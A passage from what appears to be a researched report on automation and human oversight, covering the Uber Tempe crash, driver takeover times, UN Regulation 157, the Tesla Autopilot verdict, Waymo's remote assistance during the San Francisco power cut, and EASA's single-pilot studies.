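Levels 2 and 3 feel much the same on an ordinary drive, but they differ in the warning they give in an emergency. A Level 3 driver should get a signal and some seconds to respond, while a Level 2 driver may get no signal at all, because the software may have failed to detect the hazard. The time left to react then shrinks even if the driver is not watching the road. Level 2 therefore gives ordinary motorists the kind of monitoring task that Bainbridge warned about.

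### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving equipment killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber intended the software to do all the driving on mapped routes. Because it was still being tested, an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency, much like a Level 2 driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

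| Seconds before impact | What the software classified Herzberg as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
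| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph and was some 350 feet away when its radar first detected her. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. It treated her as stationary or assumed that she would follow the lane as a vehicle would. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although it trained its operators to expect them and the operators told investigators that they met them routinely.

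The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding it would have required harder braking than Uber permitted. The limit was 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. Uber had also built in a one-second pause before emergency braking, during which the software could rule out a false alarm or the operator could take over. Nothing alerted Vasquez when the pause began. After the pause, the software was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision, not if it would only reduce the severity. It therefore sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact.

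Removing the pause alone would probably have changed little, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within that limit, braking during those 1.2 seconds would have cut the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35. Braking at the permitted maximum for the whole 1.2 seconds would have cut it to less than 20. The system lost more time before the pause, when it took 4.4 seconds after detecting Herzberg to predict the collision.

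Volvo had equipped the car with emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. The braking system prevented the collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, repeated the crash with a dummy and a standard Volvo, which either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

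### The operator and her employer

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. A camera inside the car showed that for 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards where she had put it. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same stretch of road. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg and braked only afterwards. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed that she had not.

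An attentive operator could probably have prevented the death. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and from then on Herzberg would have been within a driver's normal view. NTSB investigators calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend would have stopped the car in time. This figure is cautious because they subtracted the whole time the car needed to stop, although a car braking steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered in that time at its original speed. Allowing for that, the operator had about 2.7 seconds, less a fraction of a second for the brakes to take hold.

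The investigators named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times.

Uber had originally put two people in each test car. In autumn 2017 it reduced this to one, which let it run more cars, but that person had to watch the road and also record unusual events on the tablet. Uber seldom reviewed the in-car recordings to check on its operators, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. With so few checks, the true number was probably higher, which makes it hard to treat Vasquez's behaviour as one employee's lapse.

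The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the fact that Herzberg was impaired by drugs and crossed away from a crosswalk. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put a second person back in the car and installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds.

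A county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, which settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019). But prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried a minimum of a year in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. KTNV adds that the plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed it. Elish's "moral crumple zone" describes this outcome better than it describes the French convictions over flight 447, although Vasquez's inattention was a real cause of the death.

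### How long drivers take

Researchers have mostly measured takeovers in driving simulators. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the interval between a takeover request or a critical event on the road and the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The studies produced 520 mean takeover times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaging 2.72 seconds.

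Some of the studies compared two conditions directly, which makes it possible to say what lengthened or shortened the response.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task* | +1.19 |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 |
| Watching or reading something without holding it | +0.29 |
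| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal* | −1.41 |

*Five or fewer studies.

A handheld device delays a driver much longer than a mounted screen does, partly because the driver has to put it down and move a hand to the wheel. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, a separate analysis of 42 papers, sorts drivers' other activities by whether they occupy the eyes, ears, hands or mind. In Zhang's analysis, listening to something or doing a mentally demanding task had no clear effect on takeover time. Age had no clear effect either, perhaps because older drivers chose to respond promptly.

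The time budget affects takeover time because people don't always respond as fast as they can. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers given three seconds took over after 1.14 seconds on average, while those given seven seconds took 3.04 seconds. The average of nearly 20 seconds came from a study that gave drivers a one-minute countdown. Those drivers may have used the extra time to check their mirrors and adjust their seats, or may have seen no reason to hurry. A long takeover time is therefore not necessarily bad.

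The averages also understate the danger. They exclude drivers who never responded, and most of the experiments tested the same people more than once, which made their responses faster, whereas a driver on the road may go months without a takeover. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. At Level 2 the average was 2.14 seconds, so even an operator in Tempe who was watching the road might have had little time to spare.

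Crashes depend on the slowest drivers. Suppose that drivers take three seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and that their times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. About one driver in 50 would need more than seven seconds, and about one in 370 would need more than ten, or some 2,700 in a million takeovers. These numbers are invented, but Zhang and her colleagues found that conditions with longer average times also had more variation between drivers.

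### Hands on the wheel

The measurement stops at the driver's first action, which may come before the driver has fully understood what is happening or thought through how to respond. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

Suppose a lorry has shed its load across a motorway lane. After the takeover request, a driver drops her phone, grips the wheel within two seconds and sees the load ahead. She steers into the next lane and hits a car that she has not had time to look for. In an experiment, her takeover time of two or three seconds would count as excellent. Checking her mirror for another two seconds would have worsened her score but might have prevented the collision.

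A camera can show that a driver is looking at the road, and a sensor can detect hands on the wheel, but neither can show whether the driver has noticed the car alongside. Researchers can judge this better by measuring how near the driver comes to other vehicles and how violently the car moves after the takeover. Zhang and colleagues wanted more researchers to publish such measurements. They also thought that designers should concentrate on giving drivers more time and preparing them better, since new kinds of warning signal might save only a little time.

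### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets conditions for approving Level 3 lane-keeping systems, which drive without supervision. They may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original regulation limited them to 60 km/h, and amendments in force from January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

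Its term for a takeover request is a *transition demand*. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop beforehand if the driver doesn't respond. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem. The car keeps driving during the demand and may slow down. It must switch off any entertainment on its built-in screens as soon as the demand starts, and step up the warning within four seconds.

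If the driver still does not respond, the car performs a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, in which it turns on its hazard lights and stops. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, except after a severe failure, when it may start immediately. It should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The following distances assume that the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at that rate.

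| | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in ten seconds | 167 metres | 361 metres |
| Further distance to stop | 35 metres | 163 metres |
| Total | About 200 metres | About 525 metres |

A car approaching its exit at 130 km/h must therefore warn the driver at least half a kilometre ahead. It cannot give that much warning of an obstacle that its sensors detect late. The long-range radar on Uber's test car reached 180 metres, which a car at 130 km/h covers in five seconds. The regulation makes the car responsible for emergencies, whereas Uber's software left them to Vasquez. Under the regulation, a car that cannot avoid a collision with moderate braking must brake as hard as necessary, up to its full capacity, or swerve if that is safe, without waiting for the driver.

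The car must also keep checking that the driver is able to respond. It must detect at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate movement, within the previous 30 seconds. Otherwise it must warn the driver and, within 15 seconds, issue a transition demand. A driver who fell asleep might therefore get no warning for half a minute, and nearly a minute could pass before the car began to stop. This delay is acceptable only because the car is supposed to keep driving safely meanwhile.

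A driver can take over after a demand by holding the wheel while the car confirms that he is attentive, for example by detecting that he is looking mainly at the road or the mirrors. He can also hold the wheel and override the system by steering, braking or accelerating. These requirements are stricter than checking for hands alone, but they cannot show that he understands the traffic around him.

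Ten seconds seems a reasonable minimum for most drivers to take back control. One review that Zhang and colleagues cite considered it adequate, and another found anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. Neither conclusion covers the slowest drivers, for whom the car's stopping manoeuvre matters most. The car should stop in the safest place it can reach, but if it can't change lanes, it may stop in its own. A stationary car is in much more danger in a motorway lane than on the hard shoulder, so stopping in the lane is a poor fallback, though usually better than having nobody in control.

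### Level 3 cars on the market

*Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, which Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency updated in May 2026, describes these systems as among the first on the market to let a driver safely hand over control. Few manufacturers have sold them. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 for traffic at up to 60 km/h and later raised the limit to 95 km/h. BMW followed in 2024 with a system limited to 60 km/h. In January 2026 the press reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because demand was weak and the system was expensive to produce.

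A Level 3 system limited to certain motorways and 60 km/h is useful mainly in traffic jams, yet the manufacturer has to make the car capable of handling emergencies and stopping itself. A Level 2 system can work on many more roads with cheaper equipment, because the driver remains responsible for whatever it misses. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason to favour Level 2, which requires more attention from the driver.

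### A verdict against Tesla

NTSB investigators found that drivers' inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to crashes of Teslas using Autopilot, a Level 2 driver assistance system, at Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. After the Williston crash, they asked six manufacturers to develop better ways of detecting whether drivers were engaged.

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

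Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and he was not looking at the road. It said that no car of that time could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs accepted that McGee was partly responsible, but argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it elsewhere, and had encouraged them to trust it too much. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake if something was in front of it.

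Both accounts can be true. McGee's foot on the accelerator makes this an unusual takeover failure, because he had already taken partial control without watching where he was going. But a driver who believes the car will brake for obstacles has less reason to look up quickly, and Tesla could influence that belief through its marketing and by restricting where Autopilot worked.

The jury set compensation at about $129 million. Tesla, held 33% responsible, owed about $43 million of that. The jury also ordered it to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing its total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal, citing what it called substantial errors of law and irregularities at trial.

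## Remote staff who help driverless cars

Unlike George McGee's Tesla, a robotaxi (a taxi without a driver) has nobody on board whose job is to take over. The people who help it may be in another country. They usually provide *remote assistance*, in which the car keeps control and sends them a question when its software is uncertain about something. In *remote driving*, a distant person controls the steering and speed.

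*Fleet response* (2024), by Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, compares remote assistance to phoning a friend. Waymo's remote workers help with anything from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car may use a worker's answer or reject it. After answering, the worker returns to a pool to await a request from any other car.

### What remote staff can do

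In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies how they used remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can only advise, and that a lorry should pull off the road safely by itself if nobody answers. Tesla reported giving its staff the most control. As a last resort, they may take over a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but told Markey that it had never used the tool outside training.

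Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They do not watch the cars, so they have to learn the situation when a request arrives. This matters less than it would for a pilot, because the question is usually narrow and the car can usually wait for the answer.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that the line between advising and driving is so clear. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that a person who supplies even one necessary input may count as a driver, and that a Waymo car might drop to Level 2 for tens of seconds while it asks for help. The Level 2 label fits badly in one respect, since Waymo's staff neither watch the road continuously nor control the brakes. But his argument is stronger when the car cannot check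 the staff's answer.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that the NTSB found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Software can check a suggested path for obstacles, but when a car requests information it can't work out itself, it has little basis for detecting a wrong answer.

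### Rare, brief and not urgent

The newsletter Changing Lanes defends remote assistance as ordinary support, like a taxi driver radioing a dispatcher about a confusing situation. The companies say their cars avoid collisions without remote help. Waymo told Senator Markey that advice arrives within seconds on average, and that the car resolves most requests itself before anyone replies. It also reported that, over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. This figure is Waymo's own and covers the combined performance of the cars and the remote staff.

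Outsiders can't check whether requests are rare, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars request help. Waymo's staffing puts only a loose upper limit on the number of requests. If each answer took a worker 30 seconds, 70 workers could give 8,400 answers an hour. Waymo's cars drive a combined average of about 24,000 miles each hour, so its staff could be answering a request every three miles, or far less often.

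Markey's office also objected to transmission delays, which averaged about 100 to 300 milliseconds each way. It cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 mph travels about four metres in that time. The delay matters much less when a car is waiting at a junction, because the worker already needs several seconds to look at the scene and reply.

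About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines, which adds roughly 100 milliseconds of delay each way. They hold Philippine driving licences, and Waymo trains them on local American road rules and tests them on each kind of request. Markey's office considers this no substitute for a US licence. Its report does not establish where the worker in the school bus case was, so that case can't settle whether the training is enough. Distance is a more serious handicap when a remote worker has to drive the car directly.

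The companies say that a car that loses its connection will find a safe place to stop. This is sensible when one car has a bad signal, but a disaster that disabled the mobile network would make every driverless car in the area look for a place to stop at the same time.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for the reply. The company had added this check as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

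The table combines Waymo's account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026) with city records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | In the fleet | On the street |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | Cars meet the first dark lights without notable trouble | |
| 2:20 p.m. | | Firefighters reach the burning substation behind the power cut, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
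| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Emergency dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down | |
| 5:14 p.m. | | An ambulance sets out, meets a stopped Waymo and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 p.m. | | A dispatcher reports a Waymo blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
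| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the recall | |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to the later filing, the 829 cars that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Even if every stop had delayed a separate crossing, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no such wait. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

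The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, though it apparently counted stops rather than separate cars. It also reports that someone had to retrieve a car at least 63 times. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A Waymo blocked public transport in seven of the 42. The city thinks these figures are too low because its staff had more urgent work than recording incidents. It also found at least four incidents in which emergency crews moved cars, while Waymo knew of two.

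The surge in requests cannot explain everything, since the car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before the surge began. But Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge had delayed its answers both to cars and to calls on the emergency hotline. The people trying to clear the streets therefore had to wait too. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

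Waymo had some warning that the hotline could fail. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. The city says Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### Why ten workers can be plenty, or far too few

Remote assistance can work well for months and then fail within minutes, as a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars illustrates. Each request takes a worker 30 seconds.

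| | Ordinary day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from each car | One every two hours | Ten an hour |
| Requests from the fleet | 500 an hour | 10,000 an hour |
| Workers needed to keep up | About 4 | About 83 |
| Requests ten workers can answer | 1,200 an hour | 1,200 an hour |

On an ordinary day, ten workers should usually be enough. Cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked lorry or a closed lane, so their requests tend to be spread out over time. If the requests are independent, more than ten will be open at once only about 0.4% of the time.

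A power cut removes that independence, just as ice made flight 447's speed probes fail together. All the cars meet unlit traffic lights in the same hour, so adding cars raises the peak demand for help instead of smoothing it. A manager who looked only at average demand would miss this danger.

The rate of requests would fall below 10,000 an hour, because cars waiting for help don't reach any more traffic lights. Suppose every request stops the car until a worker answers. Ten workers release 20 cars a minute, and each released car asks for help again after six minutes on average. More than half the fleet would be stopped within six minutes of the power cut. The fleet would eventually settle at about 120 cars moving and 880 waiting, with each wait lasting about 44 minutes.

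Doubling the staff to 20 would still leave about 760 cars waiting. But if each car sent one question an hour instead of ten, about eight workers could keep up. The company would then be relying on the software for decisions that staff were meant to check, so it would need good evidence that the cars handle dark traffic lights safely without help.

### When stopping is not safe

A car that stops when it is unsure is unlikely to hurt anyone, and other drivers can usually get round it. For one car on a wide road, stopping is a reasonable safe state. Stopping is less safe at a junction, and much less safe when cars stop at one junction after another.

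Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of Waymo's cars were blocking each other. Someone may then have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if each request goes to the next available worker as a separate problem. A worker can correctly tell a car to go when another Waymo is still blocking it.

Even one stopped car can obstruct an ambulance. This happened during a shooting in Austin, Texas, in March 2026. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), a police officer got into the car after about 30 seconds, then took nearly a minute more to switch off the automation and drive it into a garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes, which is a long time for a badly injured person but far less than the 40 minutes in San Francisco.

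A fleet therefore needs its own safe state, in which cars park out of the way before the staff are overwhelmed. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors its remote staff's workload and can make fewer cars available when that workload is high. Waymo suspended rides about 55 minutes after its requests surged. By then many cars were waiting at junctions, and suspending new rides did not release them. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". The sequence of events supports him, although making cars wait for confirmation was also a design choice.

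### Changes and new rules

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in questions about unlit traffic lights, so managers can act earlier. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer questions about the lights. At the March hearing it apologised and described more training for hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. It would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many cars each remote worker supports, or when it would have more capacity. In January it had withheld the number of stops as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), but it disclosed the number three weeks later.

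These changes should help in the next power cut, but other events can affect a whole fleet. On the Fourth of July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of power in heavy San Francisco traffic and had to wait for tow trucks, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. Remote workers can't get a car with a flat battery moving by answering its questions. City officials worry most about an earthquake, which could start fires and close roads while emergency crews need the remaining routes.

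The city asked the California Public Utilities Commission to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. The commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published in September, instead deals with permits, exemptions, airports and vehicles built without driver's controls.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles acted sooner. Its rules, which took effect on 1 July 2026, require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. Jacobs reports in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis* that companies must also be able to move their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an instruction. Police can cite the company for a traffic violation, and the department can restrict or revoke its permit. The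 rules place responsibility on the company, which chooses the staffing and software, whereas prosecutors in Tempe charged only the person at the wheel.

The two-minute rule will be hard to meet if it depends on a remote worker being free. Answering the telephone quickly also helps little if nobody can then move the car. A state law, Senate Bill 1246, partly addresses this by requiring local technicians who can help with obstructions. It also requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold US licences. Companies must tell local authorities where their cars are during a system-wide failure, and will face penalties for blocking emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. The law takes effect only in July 2028, and it would not have penalised the delay to the ambulance in San Francisco until half an hour had passed.

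As introduced, the bill also limited how many cars one remote worker could monitor, but Engadget's account of the signed law mentions no such limit. A limit based on ordinary demand would have done little during the December power cut. At Waymo's ratio of one worker to 43 cars, the hypothetical fleet would have 23 workers, who would still fall far behind on the cars' questions. Answering every question would take one worker for every 12 cars, and nearly all of those workers would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

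## Flying with one pilot, and aircraft that rescue themselves

The second pilot on a long flight has little to do for hours at a time. European rules require two pilots on all commercial jet flights, and airlines carry a third or fourth on long routes so that the pilots can take turns resting. Manufacturers asked EASA to consider two ways of using fewer pilots. In *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. In *single-pilot operations*, only one pilot would be on board for the whole flight.

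### The manufacturers' case

Manufacturers argue that modern cockpits already automate most of the work of cruising, and that new systems and procedures could make up for the missing pilot. In 2022, Airbus set out seven aims for an aircraft with one pilot at the controls, including detecting a drowsy or incapacitated pilot, simplifying the cockpit, giving more help with system failures, and letting the pilot go to the lavatory safely.

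Letting one pilot fly alone for long periods would partly extend current practice. European guidance already lets one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, with another 20 minutes to recover, while the other flies. The new periods would last two to two and a half hours.

An airline would save money if it could use two pilots on a route that now needs three. But Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assumed that regulators would not change the limits on pilots' working hours, and so expected no economic benefit, only the cost of new equipment, procedures and training.

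Their report is the main result of a study that the Dutch aerospace centre NLR led for EASA. The researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They then compared how one pilot and two pilots would handle about two dozen situations, from a radio call to a hijacking. Airbus, Dassault, Embraer and two pilots' associations joined their advisory group. The subject was so sensitive that EASA kept the project off social media and out of public conferences, according to Ferraiuolo (2025), in *Final report on stakeholder engagement*.

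### Waking the other pilot

In an emergency during single-pilot cruise, the pilot who is awake has to take over the aircraft at once, then bring a sleeping colleague back into the work. People think less clearly just after waking, a state called *sleep inertia*, which earlier research suggests can last up to 35 minutes.

Zon and Roelen assumed that the impairment fades exponentially. If it falls to 5% of its starting level after 35 minutes, a pilot would still have 71% of it four minutes after waking and 28% after 15 minutes.

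In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) tested five crews in an A320 simulator in Germany. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours' sleep. At 6:30 the first officer settled down to sleep in his seat, and the captain flew alone. In three crews, the captain learned 67 minutes later that the destination airport had closed and had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes after that. In the other two crews, the fire started when the first officer had been awake for about an hour.

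| Average time after the fire warning | First officer just woken | First officer awake for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fire button pushed | 1.0 minute | 0.9 minutes |
| First extinguisher released | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Second extinguisher released | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Warning cleared | 6.1 | 2.3 |

Both groups took about the same time to complete the urgent actions. One crew took 11 minutes to clear the warning, which raised the average, but that step is not urgent. However, one of the three first officers who had just been woken judged himself unfit to act, so his captain did both jobs.

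This was a fairly mild test of sleep inertia. The researchers could measure the sleep of only two of the newly woken first officers, who had slept for an average of 38 minutes and both woke from light sleep. The researchers had planned to test ten crews in both conditions but struggled to recruit them, and five crews are too few to show that sleep inertia does little harm.

The captains may have been the bigger problem, since four of the five reported high fatigue while flying alone and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Their fatigue was probably worse because they could not have the coffee or food they would normally use to stay alert. After the airport closed, one captain worked more slowly to give his colleague time to wake up. He later wondered whether such consideration could lead pilots to make unsafe decisions.

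Some emergencies may leave a sleeping pilot too little time to respond. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, the people on board can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, the pilot would have to wake, understand the danger and put on an oxygen mask. Zon and Roelen could not say whether this was feasible.

### Deciding alone

In the second experiment, the captain rested while the first officer flew. Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, had nine crews each make two flights in an A350 simulator. A passenger became seriously ill on one flight, and two hydraulic systems failed on the other. The captains stayed awake elsewhere in the building and returned about two minutes after the first officer called them. They then had to wait 15 minutes before acting or helping to make decisions, to represent sleep inertia.

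The first officers had to choose between deciding alone and losing time. On eight of the 18 flights, they diverted towards another airport without waiting for the captain, and in four cases the crew later corrected the choice. One first officer chose Lisbon, where he would have had to land with a strong tailwind because the runway was closed in the other direction. He recognised the mistake only when he briefed the captain. Another waited for the captain as instructed and flew on towards Iceland, away from the airports in Britain, with both hydraulic systems failing.

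Five of the nine captains broke the waiting rule by helping too early on the medical flight, and six did so on the hydraulic one, often by calculating landing distances. This suggests that crews would ignore a fixed waiting time in an emergency. It doesn't show that a groggy captain would do harm, because these captains were wide awake. Letting pilots judge their own fitness is not a safe alternative, because people are poor at assessing how groggy they are.

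Several captains said they would always want to take part in a decision to divert, because they are responsible for the whole flight. Under the proposal, a captain could be responsible for a decision that someone else made while he was asleep.

The hydraulic failures took three of the nine first officers close to the limit of their mental workload, while another found the work very easy. The autopilot kept working throughout, and pilots said the same failures would have been much harder to manage on an older Airbus. Niedermeier and Buch did not run the same events with two pilots in the cockpit from the start, so their experiment shows how a lone pilot can go wrong, but not how much more often this happens than with two pilots.

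### Noticing that a pilot is ill

If a pilot flying alone collapses, nobody else is in the cockpit to notice. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American figures from the 1980s. Pilots became incapacitated in 32 recorded cases on charter and similar flights, and 32 people died, all of them on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines recorded 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely every time. The first set of figures comes from accident data and may omit lone pilots who felt ill but landed, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference, though it is still large enough to matter.

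Milder problems are far more common than collapses. Airline pilots surveyed for *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define "subtle incapacitation", and many of the cases may have been severe tiredness. A lone pilot would have nobody to notice these problems either.

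Zon and Roelen wanted any replacement for the second pilot to detect trouble as well as a second pilot does. In a 1971 simulation, colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice subtle incapacitation, with an average of 90 seconds. A flight attendant who looked in every 15 minutes would find a collapsed pilot after seven and a half minutes on average, and might miss one who was only confused. Cargo flights usually have no cabin crew.

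Eye-tracking cameras can measure how long a pilot's eyelids stay closed, but they may not work with sunglasses or in changing light. Sensors on the body or scalp could measure more, but the researchers thought pilots would reject them as intrusive. Software could look for illogical commands, but pilots give few commands during cruise. The remaining option is to make the pilot respond to a regular prompt, as on some trains.

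False alarms would be a serious problem. Zon and Roelen put the risk of sudden, complete incapacitation for pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million. If that were the rate per hour and the detector gave one false alarm every 10,000 hours, it would wake the other pilot needlessly 100 times for each real collapse. A detector that also caught drowsiness would give more useful warnings, but drowsiness is harder to measure.

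A healthy pilot may also need the lavatory. The average time between visits is a little over two hours, which is shorter than the longest period a pilot would spend alone at the controls. If the pilot left the controls before the other pilot had recovered from sleep, Zon and Roelen would count him as incapacitated.

### What the finding means

Zon and Roelen concluded that research could not currently show cruising with one pilot to be as safe as cruising with two. EASA adopted the conclusion, noting that it was based on the current cockpit design and applied within the limits of the research. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), the agency had expected this result and had already said that cockpits would need to change.

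Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to detect incapacitation, support briefings or replace the second pilot's checks, so nobody could assess how well they would work. The research therefore leaves open whether equal safety is possible. The manufacturers have to show that their proposal is safe, and so far they have not.

No simulator experiment could have settled the matter by itself either. At the 2025 rate of one fatal accident per 4.8 million flights, airlines would need more than 14 million flights without a fatal accident to be 95% confident of doing no worse. Regulators will therefore have to compare how well particular functions are performed, such as how quickly a sick pilot is noticed. On those comparisons, the researchers found gaps in capability as well as in evidence. They identified no instrument that could measure every kind of incapacitation,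 and no system or procedure that could replace a second pilot's cross-checks.

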